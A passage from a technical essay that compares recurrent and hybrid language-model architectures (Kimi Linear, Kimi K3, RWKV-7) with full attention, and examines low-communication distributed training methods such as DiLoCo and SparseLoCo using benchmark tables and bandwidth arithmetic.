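A ratio of three KDA layers to one attention layer did best, but only slightly better than one to one, so the main reason to prefer it is that it needs fewer resources to run. At fifteen to one, a 16-layer model has a single attention layer, and it did worse than a model with only attention layers. The comparison didn't include a model with only KDA layers, and its 4,096-token texts were too short to test long-distance retrieval much.

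### The Kimi Linear experiment

The main experiment compared three mixture-of-experts models, each with 48 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. One model had MLA in every layer, one was Kimi Linear, and the third was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA. Moonshot trained all three on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so differences in training data can't explain differences in their results. They could in many other comparisons between recurrent models and transformers, including RWKV-7's with Qwen2.5.

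The table gives some of the scores that *Kimi Linear* reports. The long-text tests used texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus (programming), after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
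| RULER (long text) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (long text) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 (long text) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (long text) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The Kimi Linear paper's abstract overstates the results by claiming a sizeable lead over full attention "across all evaluated tasks". Full attention was ahead on three of the eight long-text scores, and on LiveBench and EvalPlus after fine-tuning. Kimi Linear still won most of the comparisons, often by several points.

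Kimi Linear's lead on long texts depends on details of the design. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid, with the same share of attention layers, averaged a point less than full attention. A version of Kimi Linear whose attention layers had the usual position signal also averaged slightly less (51.8 against 52.2). The experiment is good evidence that Kimi Linear can match or beat full attention at this size, but it does not show that adding a few attention layers to any recurrent design would do so.

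Moonshot also trained both Kimi Linear and the full-attention model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are right. Both models trained on math problems with the same algorithm and settings. Kimi Linear's accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and the gap widened as training went on. It also improved faster on two sets of test problems, MATH500 and AIME 2025. This matters commercially because reasoning models write long texts during this kind of training, and a hybrid costs less to run when writing long texts.

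Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less memory for the KV cache because only a quarter of its layers keep one. Its speed advantage grows with the length of the text. It processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as full attention, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. When generating text after a million tokens, it reached up to 6 times the throughput of full attention, partly because its smaller cache leaves room to process more texts at once. Someone generating only one text at a time would gain less.

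### From 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and accepts up to a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA, nearly the same ratio as in Kimi Linear. In Kimi Linear, a single KDA step could shrink a channel almost to zero, which caused numerical problems when the program processed a chunk in parallel. K3 keeps every forgetting factor above 0.0067, so the program can use fast matrix multiplication throughout.

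Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest proprietary models, and ahead of the others the company tested. Independent scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which codepointer cites, are similar: 59.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57.1 for K3, and 51.1 for the next open-weight model. A model like K3, whose layers are mostly recurrent, can therefore come close to the best.

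It is harder to tell how much recurrence contributes to this in K3. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model trains about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. But that figure includes the effects of Moonshot's changes to the experts, the connections between layers, the data and the training recipe, as well as the attention. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when a program condensed its working text after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when the text could grow to a million. codepointer credits the fixed-size state for keeping the drop small, but the 24 attention layers could explain it equally well, since they keep an entry for every token.

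The memory saving is easier to attribute. Each MLA layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so K3's cache takes 27.6 GB after a million tokens. With MLA in all 93 layers, it would take 107 GB. The KDA layers add a fixed 232 MB, so the hybrid needs more memory than the all-MLA model on texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens. Recurrence therefore makes the cache at most 3.9 times smaller. MLA already makes it about 42 times smaller than ordinary attention with the same heads would, and a transformer can use MLA without recurrence.

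Part of the saving also disappears when a company serves many users. Coding agents resend the same long conversation with a little added each time, and a server avoids reprocessing the old part by keeping its cache. A KV cache has an entry for every token, so the server can resume from any point. A recurrent state changes with each token, so the server can resume only where it saved a copy. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. The number of saved copies therefore grows with the text, though in large steps.

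The same article gives two reasons, from the Moonshot researcher Jianlin Su, why K3 kept full attention in its MLA layers: the company had not found a better design, and it did not want to change too much at once. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, no longer uses full attention in any layer. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps the 69 KDA layers and gives the other 24 sparse attention from DeepSeek. A small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the layer attends only to those. The other tokens remain available for later queries, so the model can still look up exact details, but it also has to keep the cache.

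Moonshot is no longer the only developer using KDA. Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as another model that combines KDA with MLA and sparse attention.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made the opposite choice to Moonshot and went from a hybrid back to full attention. Its hybrid, MiniMax-01, used a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention, but the next generation, MiniMax-M2, used full attention in all 62 layers. On 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot published its Kimi Linear paper, Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that forms of attention that use less compute could not yet clearly outperform full attention in large production systems.

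Part of the explanation is practical. MiniMax pointed out that the software around language models has become extremely complex and that its models now have more kinds of uses. A new kind of layer has to work with all that software and for all those uses. The company found that linear and sparse attention looked attractive in theory but were harder to make work well in a production system for agents. On the blog of LMSYS (2025), the group behind another serving program, MiniMax's engineers also raised the concern that benchmark scores can differ from how a model performs in real use. If so, a hybrid may score as well as a transformer on benchmarks and still disappoint its users.

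According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax also tested a milder alternative for M2 that mixed full attention with sliding-window layers. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the tokens shortly before it. The mixture was more efficient, but MiniMax decided against it because it judged the loss of quality too great.

Other developers took the verdict seriously. Scholak (2025), whose team was "betting big" on hybrids, wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that hearing this from a major lab made one wonder whether one's own assumptions were wrong. He updated the post a day later to cover Kimi Linear.

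The two companies' findings are compatible. Lightning Attention is older than KDA, and in Moonshot's own experiment a hybrid with a different recurrent layer fell behind full attention on long texts. Sliding windows are not recurrent, so the sliding-window test is weak evidence about KDA. But M2 was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as the models in Moonshot's comparison, and a weakness might appear only at that scale. K3 makes it less likely that hybrids break down as they grow. But there is no full-attention model of the same size to compare it with, so MiniMax's doubt about whether hybrids lose some ability compared with full attention remains unresolved.

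MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, though not back to recurrence. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use a new form of sparse attention. K3.1 Pro's attention layers are also sparse, so the disagreement is now less about full attention than about whether most layers should be recurrent.

### The links between chips in K3's training

Recurrent models at this scale have still used tightly connected chips. At two bytes each, K3's parameters take up 5.6 TB, far more than any single chip can hold, and nearly all of them are in the experts. Each of the 92 expert layers sends every token to 16 of its 896 experts, which are spread over many GPUs.

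K3 compresses each token's vector to 3,584 numbers, or 7.2 KB, before sending it to the experts. If all 16 of the token's experts are on other GPUs, one trip transfers 115 KB. Training needs four trips per layer, to the experts and back in the forward pass and the same again for the gradients. Over 92 layers this adds up to 42 MB per token, so a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry the traffic of only about 30 tokens per second. Moonshot's software reduces this traffic by sending a vector only once to a GPU that holds several of the token's experts, but training still needs fast links.

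Replacing attention with KDA doesn't change this traffic, because the experts come after the sequence-mixing step. K2, which had no recurrent layers, sent vectors of 7,168 numbers to 8 experts. Chen and colleagues point out that K3's vectors are half as long and go to twice as many experts, so the volume per expert layer is the same. The compression that allowed the extra experts is a separate technique that also works in a transformer.

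Moonshot's load-balancing method also relies on fast links. When the router spreads tokens unevenly, every GPU waits for the busiest one. *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's communication library, which gives every GPU exactly the same number of tokens. When an expert has too many tokens, the library copies it to a GPU with spare capacity for that step and later sends the copy's gradients back. An expert in K3 has about 33 million parameters, so each copy moves about 66 MB. These transfers go over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

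InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot AI trained K2 on Nvidia H800 GPUs, with NVLink between the eight GPUs in each server and eight 400-gigabit-per-second links from each server to the others. Together, these eight links are 320 times as fast as a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Moonshot AI says K3's balancing method helps maintain speed when experts are spread over many GPUs, a problem that arises in large, tightly linked clusters.

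One of K3's new components, "attention residuals", adds traffic between chips. In most models, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, but attention residuals let a layer draw on the outputs of several earlier groups of layers. With pipeline parallelism, those outputs must also reach the chips that hold the later layers. Moonshot stores copies on the receiving chips to avoid sending the same outputs repeatedly, and Chen and colleagues put the remaining overhead at 4%.

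K3 needs fast links after training as well. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators that share high-bandwidth connections. *Joint Effects* simulated K3 answering requests on 192 combinations of network and software settings, and communication took 89% of the time on average (*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026)).

The hybrid design does reduce hardware needs elsewhere. Services often process a prompt on one group of machines and generate the answer on another, so they have to send the cache between them. K3's cache after a million tokens is about a quarter of the size it would be with MLA in every layer, so the transfer needs less bandwidth. According to codepointer, the small state also helped Moonshot run reinforcement learning on million-token texts with a few hundred GPUs. Both savings come from the smaller cache,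 which matters when a model generates text but doesn't reduce the exchange of gradients and expert data in training.

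## The view that the training method, not the architecture, decides how much chips must communicate

Researchers who work on low-communication training argue that an ordinary transformer can be trained over slow links if its copies synchronise every few hundred steps instead of after every step.

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). It adapts federated averaging, an older way to train one model on data spread over many devices.

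### How DiLoCo works

Training starts with M copies of the model, all with the same parameters θ. Each copy has its own share of the data and can run on a whole cluster of chips. A cycle of four stages then repeats:

1. Each copy trains alone for H steps with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models (an optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes). Copy m ends up with parameters θ_m.
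2. Each copy sends its total change, θ − θ_m.
3. The program averages these changes into one list, Δ, the outer gradient.
4. An outer optimiser applies Δ to θ, and every copy continues from the result.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of earlier outer gradients:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets the fraction of the total kept from one cycle to the next, and η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two copies move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, values in the range Google's researchers have used, the first update is smaller: 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.061. If the average change stays the same in every cycle, the updates grow towards 0.32. Momentum thus speeds up changes that continue in the same direction over successive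 cycles. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

The main experiment used a transformer with 150 million parameters. Eight copies trained with H = 500 reached a perplexity of 15.02. Data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same data and computation, while communicating 500 times as often. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50.

### The synchronisation arithmetic

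The changes that DiLoCo sends are as large as a gradient, because both contain one number per parameter. For the example model, that is 14 GB, or 112 gigabits. The table applies this to a link of 1 gigabit per second.

| Synchronisation | Data each copy sends | Time on the link | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, sent once | 14 GB | 112 s | 112 s |
| Every 500 steps, sent once | 14 GB | 112 s | 0.22 s |
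| Every 500 steps, averaged in a ring of eight | 24.5 GB | 196 s | 0.39 s |

The last row is the realistic one, because averaging in a ring nearly doubles what each copy sends.

If a step takes 20 seconds to compute, synchronising this way after every step would leave the chips working only 9% of the time. Synchronising every 500 steps (H = 500) would raise that to 98%.

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. The chips that share one copy must still exchange activations during every step. A large model needs many chips per copy, so DiLoCo lets a developer replace one big cluster with several smaller ones, each of which still needs fast internal links.

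### Streaming, decoupled and compressed variants

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak. The link is idle for 500 steps, then carries everything at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to fix this. The copies of the model synchronise a few layers at a time, on a rotating schedule. They keep training while those layers are in transit, and blend the averaged version with their own newer one when it arrives. They also round the changes they send to 4 bits per parameter.

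If the example model had eight fragments, each would be 0.44 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A copy could send one in 3.5 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, well within a 20-second step. In the team's simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, chips spent 95% of the time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas data parallelism needed 100 to 300. The required speed did not rise with model size, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending. The simulations covered only the links between data centres.

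Streaming DiLoCo still makes all copies advance in step, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. Each copy, or "learner", trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments with a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can update a fragment once a minimum number of learners (as few as one) have sent their versions. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.

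The brief wait was important in a test with eight learners on a mix of faster and slower chips. Waiting for all eight kept the chips usefully busy 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks. Updating as soon as one learner reported kept the chips busy 100% of the time but lowered the score to 51.4. With the brief wait added, the score was 55.3 and the chips were still fully busy.

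The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their available time on useful training, compared with 58% for a form of data parallelism that can continue without failed machines. A transformer with 5 billion parameters scored about the same either way (69.8 and 69.7). The actual experiments ran on thousands of chips, so the result at a million chips is a projection.

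*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) presents SparseLoCo, which makes each message smaller. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the largest changes in each block, rounded to 2 bits. Each copy stores the unsent changes in a buffer, shrinks them by 5%, and adds them to the next cycle's changes. If a parameter changes by 0.03 in every cycle, its buffered change grows from 0.03 to 0.0585 and then 0.086, until it is large enough to send. Because the buffer accumulates changes over many cycles, it also replaces the outer momentum.

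Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter transformer, using eight copies of the model. Each total below is the size of one copy's message multiplied by the number of synchronisations. The loss is the model's prediction error, so lower is better.

| Method | Synchronisations | Size of each message | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
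| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 17.2 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while communicating about 900 times less data by this count. The real saving is smaller with many copies because they select different parameters. Their messages therefore don't combine neatly into one sum, and each copy usually downloads every other copy's messages.

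Other researchers want to do without global averaging. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) have each copy exchange parameters with only one or two randomly chosen others per cycle, and let copies with slow connections train for fewer steps. Their results were close to DiLoCo's at H = 30. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* uses similar approximate averaging, on the grounds that DiLoCo's synchronisation still needs a lot of bandwidth and works poorly when machines are slow or briefly fail.

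### The penalty for more copies

Copies of a model that train separately develop different weights, and averaging those weights could reduce the model's quality. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training transformers of nine sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, with H = 30. At each size, they used the same number of training tokens for every method. The table shows the loss for five of these sizes.

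| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not run |

With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than data parallelism's at the smallest model size but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above. Charles and colleagues conclude that the method improves with scale.

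They also fitted one formula to all model sizes and numbers of copies, in which the loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Under this formula, doubling the copies raises the loss by about 0.8%. A model about 8.5% larger, trained on proportionally more tokens, would offset this increase but take roughly 18% more computation.

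The claim about scale needs qualification. DiLoCo with a single copy beat data parallelism at every size, but one copy has no communication to save. The improvement comes from the outer momentum, which hides part of the penalty for training copies separately. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies were 1.5% worse than one DiLoCo copy. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted separately for each number of copies imply that four copies should overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters. But at 10 billion, four copies were still 0.3% behind, about the same as at 2.4 billion. The researchers predicted the settings for the two largest sizes instead of tuning them individually, which may explain the shortfall. Still, these runs don't show the penalty for four copies disappearing as models grow.

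The penalty is larger with more copies and longer gaps. In Sarfi and colleagues' 512-million-parameter model with H = 50, data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69, while DiLoCo reached 2.81 with eight copies, 2.87 with sixteen and 2.93 with 32. The best SparseLoCo settings reduced these losses to 2.78, 2.80 and 2.88. In the original DiLoCo experiments, perplexity improved as copies were added, but each additional copy came with its own data and computation.

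### Training runs over the internet

*OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication of DiLoCo, trained a model across four countries on two continents and concluded that the method can be effective in specific scenarios. The table shows three larger, later runs that trained models from scratch.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer (Llama 3) | Transformer (Llama 3 style) | Transformer (OLMo style, modified) |
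| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 36 billion |
| Hardware | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100 GPUs each | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200 GPUs each | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Method | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit messages | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | Layers split across machines, compressed activations |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run with servers in North America, Europe and Asia. The servers computed for about 38 minutes between synchronisations. A synchronisation typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, so the chips spent 96% of the time computing. When the servers were on three continents, it typically took 469 seconds, and the chips spent 83% of the time computing. The system coped with servers joining and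 leaving one at a time, but when four of twelve dropped out together, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved version of the model.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a training run open to anyone with suitable hardware. A validator program tested whether a participant's changes lowered the model's loss on a small sample of data, and a blockchain system paid for useful contributions. Each cycle consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average cycle. In March 2026 the team described it as the largest run of its kind.

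Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second. If that limit applies to a participant's whole connection, it is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At the compression they report, one participant's message is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them would take ten minutes. The figures would be consistent if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, for a total of 4 gigabits per second. That is a hundred times slower than a single 400-gigabit link of the kind Moonshot's servers used for K2, but much faster than most home connections.

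Lidin and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains four-option questions on many academic subjects.

| Model | Where trained | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) | Internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
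| Psyche Consilience (40 billion) | Internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | Data centre | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Covenant-72B performs comparably to the two data-centre models of similar size. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the models differ in their training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the training method. INTELLECT-1 does slightly worse than the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained on twice as many tokens. In Jaghouar and colleagues' own tests against the first LLaMA-7B, which was trained on the same number of tokens, INTELLECT-1 scored higher on MMLU (37.5 against 35.1) and lower on HellaSwag (72.3 against 78.2). Consilience, which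 was trained with a different low-communication method, DeMo, scores no better than guessing on MMLU, but the comparison doesn't show whether the method, the data or something else was the cause.

The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence that low-communication training preserves quality, though they only cover models of up to about 10 billion parameters. The internet runs show that the method also works on real networks with unreliable participants. Even Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants at a time, who together used far fewer chips than a frontier developer does.

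DiLoCo and SparseLoCo need a full copy of the model at each location, which rules out most home computers. The company Pluralis instead gave each machine a few layers, as in pipeline parallelism. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* why this is normally impractical over the internet. In a model of this size, the activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 MB at 4 bytes per number. Sending them from one machine to the next takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second, so sending them after every one of the 32 layers would make a forward pass take about three minutes.

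Pluralis therefore changed the transformer by restricting certain matrices in every layer so that the layers' outputs all lie in the same small subspace. A machine can then describe those outputs with far fewer numbers. This made the activations about 100 times smaller and cut the time to send them to 0.05 seconds. Machines that held the same layers also compressed their gradients 64-fold before averaging them.

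The run lasted just over three weeks, and the loss fell to 2.75, in line with a centralised baseline. But the model was trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in most of Charles and colleagues' experiments, so the run was more a test of the system than an attempt at a competitive model.

Pluralis is also a counterexample to the strict view that only the training method matters, because it reduced the traffic between layers by changing the architecture. But the change did not involve recurrence, and the model still used attention.

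Reinforcement learning may also work over slow links. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using it to train a 32-billion-parameter model over a global network open to anyone, and argues that it suits such networks because it is naturally more asynchronous. Many machines can generate attempts at problems without exchanging gradients.

### Recurrent models and DiLoCo

The three pre-training runs above and the low-communication experiments that compared losses all used transformers. No published run appears to have used DiLoCo or a similar method to train RWKV, Mamba or a hybrid.

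The method should also work for recurrent models, because the outer optimiser treats a model as a list of numbers, whatever kind of layer they belong to. Synchronising every 500 steps should therefore reduce communication by the same factor of 500.

Still, an architecture can interact with separate training in ways that are hard to predict. When Decoupled DiLoCo trains a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each learner can balance the load on its experts only within its own share of the data. The developers thought this might cause problems, but in experiments, large enough models did about as well as with data parallelism. For recurrent models, it is still unknown whether averaging disturbs the parameters that control how fast the state decays. Small changes in those parameters can have a large effect over thousands of tokens.

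## Do purely recurrent models match transformers on benchmarks?

A benchmark comparison tests two architectures only if the models have similar numbers of parameters, the same training text, the same number of training tokens and about the same computation. If one model gets extra fine-tuning, with or without gradients, the other should get it too. Comparisons between models from different developers rarely match anything except the number of parameters. Researchers who train all the models themselves can match everything, but their budgets usually limit them to small models. Some recurrent models are converted from trained transformers, and much of their quality comes from the original.

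### RWKV-7 at 2.9 billion parameters

In the RWKV-7 paper's main comparison, Peng and colleagues tested their largest model against two transformers of about the same size from other developers. The English average in the table covers nine benchmarks, and the multilingual average covers six. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

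| | RWKV-7 (2.9B) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.6 trillion | 18 trillion | 15 trillion |
| English average | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| MMLU | 55.0 | 65.7 | 56.5 |
| GLUE | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.7 |
| LAMBADA | 73.4 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| Multilingual average | 61.1 | 55.6 | 58.1 |

RWKV-7 and Qwen2.5-3B have equal English averages, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ widely. RWKV-7 beat Qwen2.5-3B on six of the nine benchmarks by one to six points, but lost by nearly 11 points on MMLU and by more than 8 on GLUE. The smaller models show the same pattern. At 1.5 billion parameters, RWKV-7 averaged 67.6 and Qwen2.5 averaged 67.4, but RWKV-7 scored 43.3 on MMLU and Qwen2.5 scored 61.0.

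RWKV-7 reached its average with about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training, against 3.3 × 10²³ for Qwen2.5-3B, assuming six operations per parameter per token. This difference is weak evidence for the architecture, though Peng and colleagues present it as an advantage of their models. Qwen2.5-3B trained on about 5,800 tokens per parameter, hundreds of times the 20 or so that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. A transformer trained on a third as many tokens might have scored nearly as well. The training data also differed, which probably explains RWKV's multilingual lead.

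The 5.6 trillion tokens also span two architectures. The team lacked the computing power to start again, so it took an RWKV-6 model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, converted its parameters to the new format and trained it on another 3.1 trillion. Some documents appeared two or three times in training. Peng and colleagues expect that training from scratch on the same number of tokens would have given better results, which is plausible but untested. Llama-3.2-3B wasn't trained from scratch either. Its developer pruned and distilled it from an 8-billion-parameter model, so its token count is a poor measure of the computing power used to produce it.

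Questions from old benchmarks may also have leaked into the training data, so Peng and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text from after January 2025. They reported the results as compression rates, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a program needs to encode it. RWKV-7 could compress the new texts to 7.74% of their original size, Qwen2.5-3B to 7.66% and Llama-3.2-3B to 7.57%. RWKV-7 did better than both on fan fiction and worse than both on code.

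### Larger and newer RWKV models

By late 2026, RWKV had overtaken many transformers on this kind of test. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* covers 14 kinds of text, including code, scientific papers, news and Wikipedia articles. The RWKV models in the table are the 31 October 2026 versions, and the others are transformers.

| Model | Parameters | Compressed size (lower is better) |
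|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.3 billion | 6.291% |
| RWKV-7 | 13.3 billion | 6.603% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.9 billion | 6.723% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 billion | 6.819% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9 billion | 6.970% |
| RWKV-7 | 7.2 billion | 7.008% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 7.096% |
| RWKV-7 | 2.9 billion | 7.453% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 billion | 7.456% |

These are strong results for a small open-source project, and they show that a purely recurrent model of this size can predict text at least as well as a transformer. Three kinds of text (non-English Wikipedia articles, fan fiction and the Markdown files in code repositories) account for about 60% of the 13.3-billion-parameter model's lead over Qwen3-14B, while Qwen3-14B remains ahead on C++ code and mathematics papers. This pattern suggests that the two models were trained on different data, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from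 recurrence.

Nobody outside the project can match that data. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the model card for an earlier 13.3-billion-parameter version lists some datasets but doesn't explain how they were used. Timing may also matter, because a model finished in October 2026 may have trained on the leaderboard's test texts, or on later writing about the same subjects, which models from 2025 could not have done. The leaderboard gives no dates for these texts.

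Two transformers can also differ in score by more than a transformer and a partly recurrent model do. Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B are both transformers, and they score 7.854% and 7.096%. Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has nearly the same training recipe as Olmo 3 7B but replaces part of the attention with recurrence, scores 7.700%. The gap between the two transformers, which come from different developers and differ slightly in size, is about five times the gap between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B.

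The available scores on knowledge and mathematics come from the RWKV project. Its wiki lists a 13.3-billion-parameter model from late 2025 that scored 76.5% on MMLU, 50.2% on the harder MMLU-Pro, 92.3% on GSM8K and 76.8% on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The MMLU-Pro score rose to 61.2% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The wiki lists no transformer scores alongside these. The earlier paper allows a rough comparison, though the test settings may differ. RWKV's 7.2-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% on MMLU, about the same as the 65.7% that Peng and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-3B, a transformer less than half the size.

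That gap probably has more to do with training than with recurrence. A later 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model scored 61.3% on MMLU, up from 55.0%, after training on more data with the same architecture. According to RWKV's model card, the newer series also trains on instructions, conversations and worked reasoning before any fine-tuning, which is good preparation for exam questions.

### Models trained on the same data

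Controlled experiments remove most of these doubts. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer, a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Each model has about 380 million parameters and was trained on the same 20 billion tokens of educational web text, then on another 2 billion tokens to prepare it for texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The scores are averages over three training runs.

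| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short tasks without examples (%) | 52.6 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Perplexity on books, first 4,000 tokens | 15.39 | 15.03 | 14.86 |
| Perplexity on books, tokens 4,000 to 64,000 | 14.02 | 14.19 | 13.50 |
| Six recall tasks (%) | 41.6 | 26.2 | 43.7 |
| Finding facts in long filler text (%) | 48.2 | 21.7 | 51.5 |
| Cache and state at 64,000 tokens | 805 MB | 6 MB | 206 MB |

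The three models perform about equally well on short tasks. The recurrent model predicts the first few thousand tokens of a book better than the transformer does, and falls behind only at around 10,000 tokens. But its recall score is 15 points lower than the transformer's, and it finds fewer than half as many facts in long filler text. The first two rows of the table don't show these weaknesses. The hybrid beats the transformer on every row.

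The difference is hard to see in averages because most tokens don't depend on exact recall. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) separates the tokens that depend on it from the rest, and compares the probabilities that Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B gave to each correct next token. In prose, the hybrid's probabilities were on average about 3.9% higher for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% higher for function words such as "of" and "the". When the next token completed a long phrase that had already occurred word for word, the hybrid's advantage almost disappeared.

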